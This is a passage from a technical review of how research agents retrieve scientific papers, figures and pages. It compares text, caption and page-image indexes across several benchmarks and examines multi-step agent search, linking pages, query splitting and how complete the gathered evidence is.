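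Text search does well on figure questions because papers discuss their figures in the text. Khalighinejad and colleagues examined the best-matching passage from the right paper for 63 figure questions. It contained information from the figure's caption in 68% of cases, compared with 25% for the best-matching passages from wrong papers. Adding generated descriptions of the figures cost about $200 for the whole collection and gave the highest score on figure questions, 0.90 with ColQwen2.

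Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, searched for each paper with about ten different queries. Their benchmark, MAPLE, has 2,095 queries for 210 machine-learning papers in a collection of 73,973. A language model wrote the queries from reviewers' comments about a paper's motivation, method or results, and a filter removed queries that could be answered from the title and abstract alone.

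The best model, GritLM-7B, ranked 98.1% of the papers in the top 20 results for at least one of their queries, but only 15.7% for all of them. Requiring every query to succeed is a harsh test. On average, 62% of a paper's queries succeeded, and at that rate ten independent queries would all succeed less than 1% of the time. The breakdown by topic is more useful to someone building an agent, because agents often need numerical findings, which are the hardest to search for. GritLM-7B found the right paper for 79% of queries about motivation, 65% about method and 55% about results.

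Wei and colleagues also ran the fairest comparison so far between text and page images, using the same queries and the same model (Qwen3-VL-Embedding) for both. The table shows the average share of a paper's queries that returned that paper in the top 20 results.

| Index | One vector per paper | Several vectors, best three averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 61.4% | 71.8% |
| Text interleaved with figures | 41.7% | 69.8% |
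| Page images | 57.3% | 71.2% |

When each paper has several vectors, the scores for text and page images differ by less than a point. Interleaving has no advantage here, so its lead in arXivDoc may not hold for other kinds of question.

### Finding a half-remembered paper: SciToT

In *SciToT*, Fris, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested searches by someone who remembers parts of a paper but not its title or authors. The benchmark has 11,499 queries and 108,512 papers in five fields, and each search covers one field. One model extracted clues from a paper's text, another from its figures, and a third turned the clues into a query. One query describes a paper on removing bias from word embeddings that has a three-dimensional plot in which purple and green regions cross.

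| Index | Model | Mean reciprocal rank, first ten results |
|---|---|---|
| Page images | Qwen3-VL | 0.793 |
| Text and figures | Qwen3-VL | 0.750 |
| Text | Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters) | 0.710 |
| Figures only | Qwen3-VL | 0.637 |
| Text | BM25 | 0.123 |
| Figures only | OpenCLIP | 0.035 |

Page images clearly outperform text here, but the test favors them. Fris and colleagues deliberately put more visual clues into the queries than people normally give. In a sample of 51 real requests from question-and-answer sites, about 16% mentioned a figure and 8% described its colors or layout. Qwen models also extracted the clues, which may have helped the Qwen models that did the searching.

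### Does the wording of the question explain the conflict?

The five comparisons differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Target | Source of the questions | Better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | One of 63,825 figures | Figures | Captions, by far |
| Shorten and colleagues | One of 3,230 pages | Pages | About level |
| Khalighinejad and colleagues | One of 8,210 papers | Passages, tables, figures | Text, but unclear for figure questions |
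| Wei and colleagues | One of 73,973 papers | Reviewers' comments | About level |
| Fris and colleagues | One of about 20,000 papers | Clues from text and figures | Page images |

Caption search had an advantage if the model that wrote the questions saw the captions, but Kumar and colleagues don't specify whether it saw the caption, the image or both. Lexical search of the captions found only 4% of the figures, which suggests that the questions shared few distinctive words with the captions, although the lexical scorer was weak.

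To avoid favouring text search in their test on reference atlases, Zafeiriou and colleagues had a language model write 218 queries from topic names alone, without seeing any figure or caption. A person then graded the results without knowing which search had found them. On a version of nDCG that uses those grades, caption search scored 0.85 in forensic pathology, 0.87 in dentistry and 0.76 in geology, while the best image encoder scored 0.54, 0.51 and 0.27. BM25 on the captions also beat every image encoder. The queries still favour text search, because they name findings in specialist terms, as captions do.

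Tohfa and Villaescusa-Navarro directly measured the effect of copying. In their full astronomy index, the model that wrote the queries did see the captions, and 9.4% of queries shared five or more consecutive words with the target caption. Dropping those queries lowered recall@20 only from 0.661 to 0.645. Copied wording therefore inflates caption scores slightly, but not enough to explain a gap like the one in Mainz.

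What the question is about matters much more. In arXivDoc, the same figure index with the same model scored 0.22 on text questions and 0.83 on figure questions. In the astronomy index, short expert queries found the right figure in the top 20 for 80% of targets, but vague queries that left out names and quantities did so for only 40%. Captions work well for finding a figure by what it is evidence for, but poorly for finding one that someone half remembers seeing. This is the best-supported explanation for the conflict, though none of these studies tested the same request phrased both by topic and by appearance.

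### Figures and pages

A page image includes the caption and the surrounding prose, so searching page images is partly a text search. In SciToT, Qwen3-VL scored 0.793 with whole pages and 0.637 with figures alone. In arXivDoc the gap was wider, 0.69 to 0.35 over all questions. On figure questions, however, every model tested with both did at least slightly better with cropped figures than with whole pages. Whole pages probably have the overall advantage because of the words on them, which would help explain why image search failed in Mainz, where each figure was on its own.

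Image search loses accuracy faster than text search as the amount of text on a page grows. Khalighinejad and colleagues found this by taking text from 130 papers and rendering between 500 and 8,000 tokens of it as a single page, while keeping the queries the same. Their scientific pages average 947 tokens. On ViDoRe, a benchmark of slides and reports with only 108 to 704 tokens per page, the best page-image model beat text search on all four sets they tried. Some of that lead may come from incomplete labels. In a sample of 100 queries where text search had apparently failed, a language-model judge found that 22 had a correct result the benchmark hadn't marked.

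Which text is worth indexing also depends on the search target. *DiagramBank* (2026) tests searches for one exact diagram using long queries that a language model wrote from the paper's text. Searching captions alone ranked the right diagram first for 72.9% of queries. Averaging in title and abstract similarity lowered this to 65.0%, probably because every diagram in a paper shares the same title and abstract. But in the astronomy pilot, putting the title in front of each caption nearly doubled recall. The title helps mainly when a caption is too terse to identify its subject.

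### What the encoder learned from

OpenCLIP was trained on pictures and captions from the web, most of which are not scientific plots. Qwen3-VL-Embedding is built on the Qwen vision-language models, which can read documents. On the same arXivDoc figures and questions, OpenCLIP scored 0.60 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding scored 0.83. On SciToT figures, they scored 0.035 and 0.637. Training clearly matters, and all three image encoders in the Mainz test were of the older, web-trained type.

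It can't be the whole explanation for Mainz, since OpenCLIP did find many of the right papers in arXivDoc. In arXivDoc, any figure from the right paper counted and the papers came from many fields, while Mainz required the exact figure from a collection with thousands of plots of similar magnetic measurements. Those differences may explain the rest of the gap, but this is conjecture. Kumar and colleagues did not try an encoder trained on documents, so nobody knows how much one would narrow the gap.

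An encoder trained on documents does not help with unfamiliar pictures either. On the atlases, which contain many photographs of injuries, teeth and rocks, Qwen3-VL-Embedding scored 0.47, 0.41 and 0.23, below SigLIP 2 in all three fields. Two encoders trained on biomedical images also scored below SigLIP 2 in the medical fields. Descriptions generated by a small local model scored between 0.28 and 0.41 and added nothing to the captions. Zafeiriou and colleagues believe that naming the finding requires the caption writer's specialist knowledge.

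### The size of the collection, and when to fuse

Larger collections make every search harder. Kumar and colleagues measured passage recall@10 in Mainz as the collection grew.

| Documents | Dense | Lexical | Both, fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 9,642 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.63 |

Recall for finding any passage from the right paper, an easier task, fell from 0.97 with 500 documents to 0.87 with 10,019. An agent tested on a few hundred papers is therefore likely to have lower recall in a full library.

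The better search method does not seem to depend on collection size alone. Page-image search beat text search in SciToT, with about 20,000 papers per search, but only matched it in IRPAPERS, with 166. Image search could still lose accuracy faster than caption search as a collection grows. We can't tell from the Mainz results, because Kumar and colleagues tested image search at only one collection size.

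Fusion lowered recall at every size tested. But on the laboratory's wiki of 749 pages, where lexical search had a recall of 0.92 and dense search 0.98, fusing them did not lower recall. In IRPAPERS, the text and image lists were about equally good and failed on different questions, and fusion helped. An agent's developer should measure each index separately before merging the results.

### Which questions suit which index

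An agent with both indexes can choose one for each question. The evidence suggests these starting points:

- **A named material, method, condition or finding:** search the captions and passages. This covers most questions about what a paper reports.
- **An exact name or acronym:** use lexical search. Image embeddings have no way to require that a particular string appears on the page.
- **The look of a half-remembered figure:** search page images, with an encoder trained on documents. If the agent has only captions, it can read far down the list. In a small test by Tohfa and Villaescusa-Navarro, the right figure was in the top 50 for 14 vague queries but came first for only one. After a language model had read the 50 captions and reordered them, it came first for eight.
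- **A value in a table:** start with text, but try several queries. Table questions had the lowest scores in arXivDoc with nearly every index that included the papers' text, and queries about tables were among the hardest in MAPLE.
- **Positions or shapes in a plot:** find the paper through its text, then open the figure as an image. For the sodium cell, the agent can search for "sodium cell, tin anode, capacity against cycle number" and look for the crossing once it has the plot open.

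An agent may not be able to tell these cases apart reliably. Shorten and colleagues propose letting the agent adjust the weight of each index to suit the question, but they did not test this. When the case is unclear, searching both indexes and keeping the two result lists separate takes one extra search and prevents a weak list from worsening the results, as it does when the lists are fused.

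## How the agent plans its searches and follows evidence from page to page

An agent can open some of the pages a search returns and use what it reads to write a better query. The most detailed test of this on scientific papers is *VisDocAgentBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent has to find a particular page in a collection.

### The search loop

The agents in this benchmark run the same kind of loop as Zhong and colleagues' agent, with each action and observation added to the history. Hu and colleagues set a budget *B* of 12 steps and ask for a ranking instead of a written answer. When the search ends after *T* steps, the planner turns its whole history *h* into a ranked list of *K* pages, ten in this case:

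$$R^K=\pi_{\text{out}}(h_T),\qquad T\le B$$

The agent can use only what its tools return. *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026) points out that in many systems the images on a retrieved web page never reach the model, or are not available in later steps. Its harness stores each image under a fixed name so that the model can return to it. In VisDocAgentBench, a search returns page identifiers and similarity scores, with no titles or snippets, so the agent has to open a page to see what it contains. It can open up to ten pages at a time as images, crop regions from them, or request the OCR text of one page.

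### A search in twelve steps

In one run, GPT-5.6-sol had a query that started from a failed request about a high-priority task. The agent had to identify the type of failure and the broader family it belonged to, then find the target, a page with a yellow-labelled example of an error named after that family. Two other pages, the linking pages, contained the names that connect the query to the target.

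| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the yellow-labelled examples and the high-priority task | First linking page ranks 2nd; the second and the target are absent from the top 30 |
| 2 | Open ten pages, including the first linking page | It names the failure: "Action–Operation Misalignment" |
| 3 | Search for that name and its broader family | Linking pages rank 3rd and 6th, the target 7th |
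| 4 | Search again, stressing the yellow label | Same ranks |
| 5 | Open ten pages, including the second linking page and the target | The agent sees a classification of errors and a yellow-labelled candidate |
| 6–7 | Search with the original wording again and recheck the best candidates | The target falls to 18th; no better candidate turns up |
| 8–9 | Read the OCR text of two similar-looking pages | Both show other errors |
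| 10 | Read the text of the second linking page | The family includes "Grounding/Spatial Error" |
| 11 | Read the text of the target | Its yellow-labelled example shows that error |
| 12 | Submit the ranking | The target is first |

In step 2, the agent found a name that was not in the query. Searching for that name moved the target from outside the top 30 to 7th place, but the target dropped again when the agent went back to the original wording. The agent used most of the later steps to check pages, because several had yellow labels and only the text showed which was the right one.

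### Pages that lead to the answer without containing it

The agent needed the first linking page in this run to know what to search for, even though that page doesn't answer the query. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tried to measure how often such documents matter. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, letting it search Wikipedia text up to four times per question.

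One question is which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early search returns a passage that identifies Linda Lingle as the sixth governor but doesn't mention her party. A model can't answer the question from this passage alone, but the agent needs her name for its next search.

The researchers deleted the documents the agent had read from the results, one at a time, and reran the search from that point each time. They then combined three measures into one score: whether the final answer got worse, whether the next query found less gold evidence, and whether the agent needed more steps. Separately, they gave a model each document alone and checked whether it improved the model's answer.

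How much a document helped the agent's search was almost unrelated to how much it helped a model that read only that document. Across 23,322 cases, the rank correlation was −0.026, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. About 36% of the documents helped the search but not the model that read them alone.

That 36% is weaker evidence than it looks. As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge, only 3.3% of documents helped the lone reader, so nearly every document that helped the search was bound to be one that didn't help the lone reader. If the two measures were independent, the expected share would be 35.6%. Deleting a document also slightly improved the final answer on average, which suggests that some of the apparently helpful documents changed the course of the search only by chance.

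The evidence on how these documents help is firmer. The agent picks up useful names and searches for them. Names concentrated in the gold documents appeared in its next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in other documents. However, the experiment did not confirm that the useful names come especially from documents that look useless on their own. It also tested one small model searching Wikipedia, which gives limited evidence about agents searching papers.

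### Rewriting and splitting the query

Agents also reword queries to suit the index. *CollEX* (Schneider, Baba Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for browsing records of objects in university collections. In one example, a user wants to see beautiful minerals, and the system searches its image index for "a photo of beautiful minerals, geology". The new wording is probably closer to the captions the image encoder was trained on.

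Abdallah, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Argus-Retriever*, measured what an agent adds to a strong search tool, one that uses late interaction to search page images. With a single search, the tool averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.603 on public tasks from ViDoRe V3, which cover subjects from physics to finance. They then gave the tool to an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, which could rewrite or split the query, search repeatedly and choose the final ten documents. The average rose to 0.648, with gains on six tasks. Because the agent also read snippets and set the final order, some of the gain may come from better ranking rather than better queries.

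Splitting a question is most useful when the evidence is spread over several documents. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested splitting in *Doc-Researcher*, using M4DocBench, their set of 158 expert-written questions. The collection has 304 documents. Just over half are computer science papers, and the rest concern insurance, education and finance. On average, a question needs evidence from 3.8 documents and 7 pages.

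Searching with sub-questions instead of the whole question had very different effects on text and image search:

| Search model | Page recall@15, whole question | Page recall@15, sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding (text) | 42% | 50% |
| BGE-M3 (text) | 41% | 47% |
| ColQwen (page images) | 34% | 33% |
| Jina v4, many vectors (page images) | 35% | 39% |
| Jina v4 (text passages and cropped figures) | 49% | 50% |

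The difference may be due to how the system merged results. For text, a reranker picked the best passages from all the sub-questions' results. Dong and colleagues had no good reranker for images, so they took the same number of results from every sub-question, even when the matches were poor.

### Choosing between text and images

An agent with both kinds of index must decide which one to search at each step. *MC-SEARCH* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision on 3,333 Wikipedia-based questions that take almost four steps to answer on average. At each step the model writes a sub-question and picks one of three actions: search the text, search the images with a text query, or search the images with a picture the user supplied. It receives only the top result, answers the sub-question, and decides whether to continue.

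Each question comes with a reference chain that specifies which steps need a text search and which need an image search. The table shows for how many of those steps the models used the right kind of search.

| Steps in the reference chain | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text steps, question includes a picture | 79% | 83% |
| Image steps, question includes a picture | 87% | 64% |
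| Text steps, question is text only | 84% | 90% |
| Image steps, question is text only | 29% | 1% |

When the question contained no picture, the two models rarely used the image index. Most questions about papers contain no picture. Someone asking about the sodium cell, for example, types a sentence, even though the answer is in a plot. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at choosing which index to search. VisDocAgentBench doesn't test this, because it gives each agent only an image index or only a text index.

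Doc-Researcher searches both the text and image indexes for every sub-question, so its planner does not have to choose between them. A text model embeds the passages, and an image model embeds the figures and tables. The planner writes the sub-questions, uses document summaries to choose which documents to search, and decides whether to search summaries, passages, pages or full texts. The system then searches, discards irrelevant results and checks whether the evidence is sufficient. If it is not, the system writes new sub-questions.

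With DeepSeek-R1 as the language model, this system answered 50.6% of the M4DocBench questions correctly. When it used text search alone, with written descriptions in place of the figures, it answered 45.6% correctly, or eight fewer questions.

Without the planner, accuracy fell to 42.9%, and with two other language models it fell by 6 and 8 points. The planner sometimes discarded documents the system needed. Using DeepSeek-R1, the system found 83% of the gold documents with the planner and 84% without it. But it found 58% of the gold pages with the planner and 55% without it, probably because less of its search went to irrelevant documents.

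Dong and colleagues also report that earlier systems, which search only once, scored at most 15.8%. Those systems used a different model to write the answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of repeated searching. Comparing Doc-Researcher with itself is a better test. Its score rose by 7 to 11 points, depending on the language model, between one round of searching and five, and most of the gain came by the third round.

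*Open-Source Agentic Hybrid RAG Framework for Scientific Literature Review* (Nagori, Casonatto and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that chooses between a vector store of passages and a graph of papers, authors, keywords and citations. The agent decides which to query using five worked examples for each in its prompt. The graph suits questions such as which papers cite a given paper, which are hard to answer by comparing embeddings. The tests used synthetic questions and covered only text.

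### What training changes

Early visual search agents combined separate parts, such as a planner, a reasoning model and a set of image tools. *WeAgent-MMSearch* describes a shift towards using reinforcement learning to train one vision-language model to both reason and search. The model attempts whole searches, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that led to a reward.

*VGR-Searcher* (2026) first trains a model to imitate the steps a stronger model takes when solving questions with search tools, then trains it further with reinforcement learning. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) trains agents over several turns of searching in long documents. Its planner receives the table of contents and the figure captions before the first search, so it has a list of the figures even when the question doesn't mention one.

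Ning and colleagues measured the effect of training by imitation alone. They fine-tuned two open models on step-by-step searches that included the sub-questions, the choice of index, the evidence and the intermediate answers.

| Average change after training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reference evidence found | +16 points | +12 points |
| Word overlap with the reference answer (F1) | +14 points | +3 points |

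Almost all the improvement in finding evidence came on questions that need images. On text-only chains, the first model gained 6 points and the second lost 1. Training therefore seems to have mainly corrected the models' neglect of images. It also brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B's number of steps closer to the reference, from a difference of about four to about one. The training searches were of the same kind as the test questions, so the gains could be smaller on scientific papers.

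### Queries that need no, one or two linking pages

The planners in VisDocAgentBench are general-purpose models with a prompt and a set of tools. The collection has 2,375 page images from 100 papers published in 2026, with ten papers on each of ten topics, such as computer-use agents and video generation. Each of the 120 queries has one target page. Of these queries, 40 describe the target directly, 40 depend on one linking page and 40 depend on two.

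To build the queries, a language model extracted concepts and relations from the pages and joined them into paths. One of the researchers and an AI reviewer scored each path against the full papers, and a path needed at least 60 out of 100 from both to be kept. The final query gives the starting point, the relations and the general look of the target, but leaves out the concepts that link the pages. For example, it might describe the target as the page where a policy uses a mechanism summarized in a stacked latency chart, without naming the mechanism.

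The main measure is recall@1, the share of queries for which the target comes first.

| System | Index | No links | One link | Two links | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, Nemotron ColEmbed | Page images, many vectors per page | 97.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Static, Qwen3-VL-Embedding | Page images, one vector per page | 40.0% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 20.8% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 5 | Page images, one vector per page | 92.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
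| Agent, GPT-5.6-sol | Page images, one vector per page | 85.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 61.7% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5 without thinking | Page images, one vector per page | 35.0% | 17.5% | 5.0% | 19.2% |
| Static, BM25 | OCR text | 15.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 5 | OCR text, one vector per page | 47.5% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Late interaction almost always finds a page that the query describes directly, and it does better than any agent on those queries. But it almost never ranks the target first when two links are missing. Agents do far better on linked queries, even though they search the weaker index, which stores one vector per page. Hu and colleagues did not give any agent the late-interaction index, so the best combination may still be untested.

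Tools don't help much without a capable planner. Qwen3.5 scored 19.2% with thinking turned off, slightly below the 20.8% that the same index scored with no agent. With thinking turned on, it scored 27.5%. Claude Opus 5 ranked the target first most often, but Claude Fable 5 had the target in its final ten pages for more queries (80%, compared with 75% for Opus 5).

Every planner did better with page images than with OCR text, by 12.5 to 33.3 points. The gap is much larger than in most of the static comparisons, probably in part because of how the test was designed. Every query describes what the target looks like, and the researchers kept captions out of the wording. The text index also has one vector per page instead of one per passage, and returns no snippets. The gap varied by topic. With GPT-5.6-sol, the two indexes tied on two of the ten topics, while on papers about 3D and spatial intelligence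 the image index scored 69% and the text index 8%.

### Which abilities matter most

Hu and colleagues removed one ability at a time from the GPT-5.6-sol agent and measured recall@1 again.

| Version | Page-image search | OCR-text search |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| No cropping | 64.2% | 34.2% |
| No access to page text | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| No repeated search | 53.3% | 27.5% |
| No opening of pages as images | 45.8% | 15.0% |

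Opening pages and reading them closely can help an agent more than extra searching. In *Locate, Judge, Read* (2026), removing the component that reads pages closely lowered the system's score by 9.8 points on MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark of long documents with many charts and tables. The system did worse without this component than when it kept the component but searched less. On a text-only benchmark, removing the component made no difference.

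With page images, about four-fifths of the agent's gain over the plain search ranking came from examining the results of a single search. A version that searched only once took the top 30 pages, had the model examine them all in groups of three, and ranked them. It scored 53.3%, compared with 20.8% for the plain ranking from the same index. Repeated searching added another 8.3 points, or ten queries.

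With page images, repeated searching raised the score by 7.5 points on direct queries, 12.5 on queries with one missing link and 5 on queries with two, where it should have helped most. With OCR text, it lowered the score on two-link queries by 2.5 points, which is one query. Some linked queries evidently contain enough clues to recognize the target without following the links, since the version without repeated search still got 35% of the two-link queries right using page images.

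Without access to page text, recall@1 with page images fell by 7.5 points on direct queries and 10 points on one-link queries, but rose by 12.5 points on two-link queries. The agent used the steps it saved to run more searches and open more pages. With a limit of 12 steps, careful checking can leave too few to follow a second link. Cropping changed the results by only three queries in either direction, too few to show whether it helps.

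The researchers also tried giving the agent all the linking pages at the start, without telling it what they were for, and kept the query, tools and budget the same.

| Queries and index | Target first, normal run | Target first, pages supplied | Target in top ten, normal run | Target in top ten, pages supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link, page images | 60.0% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Two links, page images | 40.0% | 45.0% | 52.5% | 75.0% |
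| One link, OCR text | 40.0% | 52.5% | 40.0% | 52.5% |
| Two links, OCR text | 27.5% | 37.5% | 45.0% | 52.5% |

This is the most direct evidence from scientific papers that pages without the answer help an agent find it. But even when given every linking page, the agent failed to rank the target first on more than half of the two-link queries. The difficulty lies both in finding the links and in working out how they fit together.

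### Where the target pages get lost

The logs of the full GPT-5.6-sol runs show how far each target got.

| Stage | Page-image search | OCR-text search |
|---|---|---|
| Target appeared in a search result | 100 of 120 (83.3%) | 70 of 120 (58.3%) |
| Agent then examined it | 85 of 100 (85.0%) | 51 of 70 (72.9%) |

The agent rarely lost a target it had examined. With either index, at least 94% of examined targets made the final ten, and at least 82% of those were ranked first. Li and Zhao's agents also lost many targets by not looking inside papers they had already found. In VisDocAgentBench, the agent lost more targets in the search itself, especially with OCR text, where 50 of the 120 targets never appeared in any result.

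A failed run shows both kinds of loss. The query involved an example about turning down a phone's brightness and a comparison between benchmarks that led to a different paper. None of the three relevant pages appeared in the agent's first six steps. At step 7 the agent guessed the name of a benchmark, and the first linking page appeared in 18th place, but the agent opened ten other pages. It then settled on DragOn, the paper that contained the brightness example, and searched for more of its pages. The linking page rose to 4th place, but the agent still did not open it.

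The agent's last search ranked the second linking page 25th and the target 34th. It opened neither and, with one step left in its budget, submitted a page of DragOn's text as its first choice. In the successful run, the agent had opened the first linking page straight away and searched for the name it found there. This time, it acted as if the answer had to be in the paper with the starting clue.

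The benchmark's main gap is that it has few links between papers. Of the 80 linked queries, 74 stay within one paper and only six cross from one paper to another. With page images, GPT-5.6-sol ranked the target first on 53% of the same-paper queries but on only one of the six cross-paper queries. With OCR text, it got none of the six. Six queries are too few for a reliable estimate, and all of them connect papers through a shared name. None tests whether an agent can follow a citation, which it would need to do to get from the sodium-cell plot in Paper A to the definition in Paper B.

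## Gathering evidence from several papers and deciding when to stop

An agent answering a question that draws on five papers has to find all five, usually without knowing how many there are. It also has to decide when to stop, and a search that returns nothing new doesn't prove that the agent has found them all.

### Why five papers are harder than one

Suppose an agent has an 85% chance of finding any paper it needs. Given five questions that need one paper each, it finds the evidence for about four of them. Given one question that needs five papers, its chance of finding everything is much lower, assuming each find is independent of the others:

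$$0.85^5\approx 0.44$$

Average recall is 0.85 in both cases, so recall alone doesn't show the difference. The agent would need a 98% chance of finding each paper to have a 90% chance of finding all five.

How much a missing paper matters depends on the question. If someone asks which of five tin anodes lasts longest and the agent finds only four of the five papers, it will still name the right anode unless the missing paper covers that anode. If the question asks for the average lifetime, almost any missing paper makes the answer wrong.

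In real searches, finding one paper is only roughly independent of finding another. Papers on one topic share vocabulary, so a query tends to find several of them or miss them all. If the agent always found or missed the five papers together, it would have the full set for 85% of questions. But one paper can also push another out of the same list of ten results, which spreads the misses over more questions. If the agent never missed more than one paper per question, it would have the full set for only 25% of questions (1 − 5 × 0.15).

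Some papers are also harder to find than others. If an agent has a 95% chance of finding each of four papers and a 45% chance of finding a fifth, the average is still 85%, but the chance of finding all five is 37%.

*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for research agents from the Allen Institute for AI, compares this kind of arithmetic with results on a different task, carrying out a whole research project. The best agent completed about 70% of the individual steps. At that rate, it would complete ten independent steps in a row about 3% of the time, but it completed all the steps of a project only 1% of the time. The difference may arise because some steps are harder than others.

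### VecTree-RAG: from paper to section to page

VecTree-RAG, which Zhong and colleagues published in July 2026, uses one method to find papers and another to find the right pages inside them. It does not embed passages at all. It prepares each paper in four steps:

1. A parser converts the PDF to text, page by page. A language model reads the pages in overlapping groups and lists each section's number, title and first page.
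2. Software checks that each title appears within one page of where the model placed it, and has the model redo the failures up to three times. In 61 biology papers, this raised the average share of titles that passed from 91.0% to 92.4%.
3. The list becomes a tree of sections and subsections. The model summarizes each section, unless it is short enough to keep as it is.
4. The system embeds one entry for the paper as a whole and one for each top-level section.

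A collection of *N* papers with an average of *S* top-level sections therefore needs *N*(1 + *S*) embeddings. With eight sections per paper, the 124 papers in MOSAIC would need only 1,116. This saves storage, but the language-model steps needed beforehand took about four minutes per paper. The software checks only the titles. If a summary leaves out an important result, the agent may never open the page that contains it.

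When a question arrives, the agent works through three layers of tools, each of which returns more text than the last.

The system searches the paper and section entries by embedding and by BM25, then merges the rankings with reciprocal rank fusion. A paper can rank highly because of its overall topic or one section. Each result takes about 50 tokens and names the matching sections.

**Navigation.** The agent opens a paper's section tree, which usually takes 200 to 500 tokens, and uses the summaries to choose pages.

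**Reading.** The agent requests up to ten pages at a time, at 500 to 2,000 tokens each, or opens a figure as an image.

The search layer also has filters, which the developers call relevance gates. One removes papers that score poorly in both rankings. In collections of more than 50 papers, another removes any result whose fused score is less than 40% of the top result's. If the top paper is first in both rankings, a paper that appears in only one of them is kept only if it ranks 16th or better. This filtering could remove useful papers when a question needs several, but Zhong and colleagues tested the system without the gates only on questions with a single source.

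### What the agent gathered on MOSAIC

A MOSAIC question has about five gold pages on average. The table gives averages over three runs of all 49 questions.

| System | Evidence recall | Evidence precision | Coverage | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static search, 232 passages | 0.661 | 0.019 | 0.294 | 194,187 |
| Static search, best 10 of 30 after reranking | 0.153 | 0.076 | 0.114 | 16,648 |
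| RAPTOR (static search of a tree of summaries) | 0.404 | 0.050 | 0.073 | 18,917 |
| Search-o1 (agent searching passages) | 0.411 | 0.086 | 0.318 | 409,748 |
| VecTree-RAG | 0.586 | 0.221 | 0.532 | 279,337 |

These averages imply that VecTree-RAG read roughly 13 or 14 pages per question and found three of the five gold pages. The static search with 232 passages drew on about 180 pages and found slightly more than three. Its low coverage suggests that the model had trouble picking the evidence out of so much text.

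Distraction is probably only part of the explanation. The static system also had to write its answer in a single step, while the agents could read a little, search again and read more. Search-o1 found much less of the evidence than the 232-passage search but had slightly higher coverage.

Finding three of five gold pages still leaves the evidence far from complete. If the agent found each page independently, it would find all five for about 7% of the questions.

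The same pattern appeared on QASPER, where each question concerns one paper that the system already has. VecTree-RAG found fewer of the gold paragraphs than plain static search (74% vs. 88%) but answered more questions correctly (80% vs. 75%). It used about five times as many tokens and took 46 seconds per question instead of 11.

The way Zhong and colleagues wrote the MOSAIC questions may favor their own system, VecTree-RAG. They grouped papers by keyword overlap and by the similarity of their SPECTER2 embeddings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then drafted each question, with its answer and list of evidence, from selected pages of a group. VecTree-RAG also searches with SPECTER2, so the papers behind each question are likely to lie close together in its index.

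Automatic checks tested whether the pages supported the answer, whether a model could answer without them, and whether the question needed several papers. For questions that call for a new conclusion, another check tested whether one paper was enough. The model repaired drafts that failed the checks on support or number of papers. DeepSeek models also wrote and graded the systems' answers. Evidence recall and precision don't depend on the grader, but they depend on whether the model marked the right pages as gold.

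Zhong and colleagues tested the parts of the design by removing them one at a time and running the agent on 54 questions from LitQA2.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.5% | 127,872 |
| No section tree | 90.4% | 194,821 |
| No vector search | 81.1% | 490,482 |
| No relevance gates | 90.6% | 104,215 |

Each question is worth almost two points, so only the difference from removing vector search is likely to be real. Without vector search, the agent had to look through the section trees of all 61 papers, which nearly quadrupled the cost. The section tree mainly saved tokens. The test doesn't show which parts matter most when an agent needs five papers.

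### Finding every relevant paper

Some requests have no fixed number of sources. For example, a researcher may want every paper that uses a certain method. Agents are much less reliable at finding all of these papers than at finding a single paper.

In October 2025, Bragg and colleagues reported results for both kinds of search. On 75 biology questions from LitQA2, Asta Paper Finder, an agent built for literature search, scored 90.7 out of 100, and a general ReAct agent using GPT-5 scored 82.7. On PaperFindingBench, which has 267 harder requests for computer science papers, the two agents scored 39.7 and 26.4. The tests differ in field and design, so the number of papers explains only part of the drop. Asta Paper Finder was also cheaper, at $0.06 per request compared with $0.43 for the ReAct agent.

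Finding one paper can be easy even without an agent. *Paper Circle* (Kumar, Chadha and colleagues, April 2026) used 50 queries, each built from a phrase in the target paper's title, keywords or abstract. The best agent found the target for 40 queries, and BM25 keyword search found it for 39. In a later test, adding a reranker raised the share of targets in the top five from 92% to 94%, but each query took about 15 minutes instead of half a minute.

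Following citations helps most when keyword searches stop turning up new relevant papers. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (May 2026) describes a system that takes a full paper as its query, searches for related work and then follows citation links. It found about ten times as many of the papers cited by the query paper as plain keyword search did, but this measure favors a system that follows citations. Researchers also cite papers for reasons other than topic, such as crediting software, so the cited papers a search misses are not always relevant.

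One request in *ScholarQuest* (June 2026) was for papers on deep reinforcement learning for video summarization, and 11 papers qualified. An agent called PaperScout found nine with its first four searches. It found the other two by following citations from papers it already had, finishing the set after 20 tool calls. Two other agents stopped with eight and seven. An agent that stopped after a few searches without a new paper could easily have missed the last two.

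The most thorough test of completeness so far is *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, November 2026). In each of its ten tasks, an agent had to return every matching document from a collection of 4,676 to 290,956 documents. One task was to find every biomedical paper that reports a certain adverse drug reaction. Others used court opinions, contracts, code and factual claims. The agents could search files and write code, but had no ready-made vector index. The main results are for random halves of each collection.

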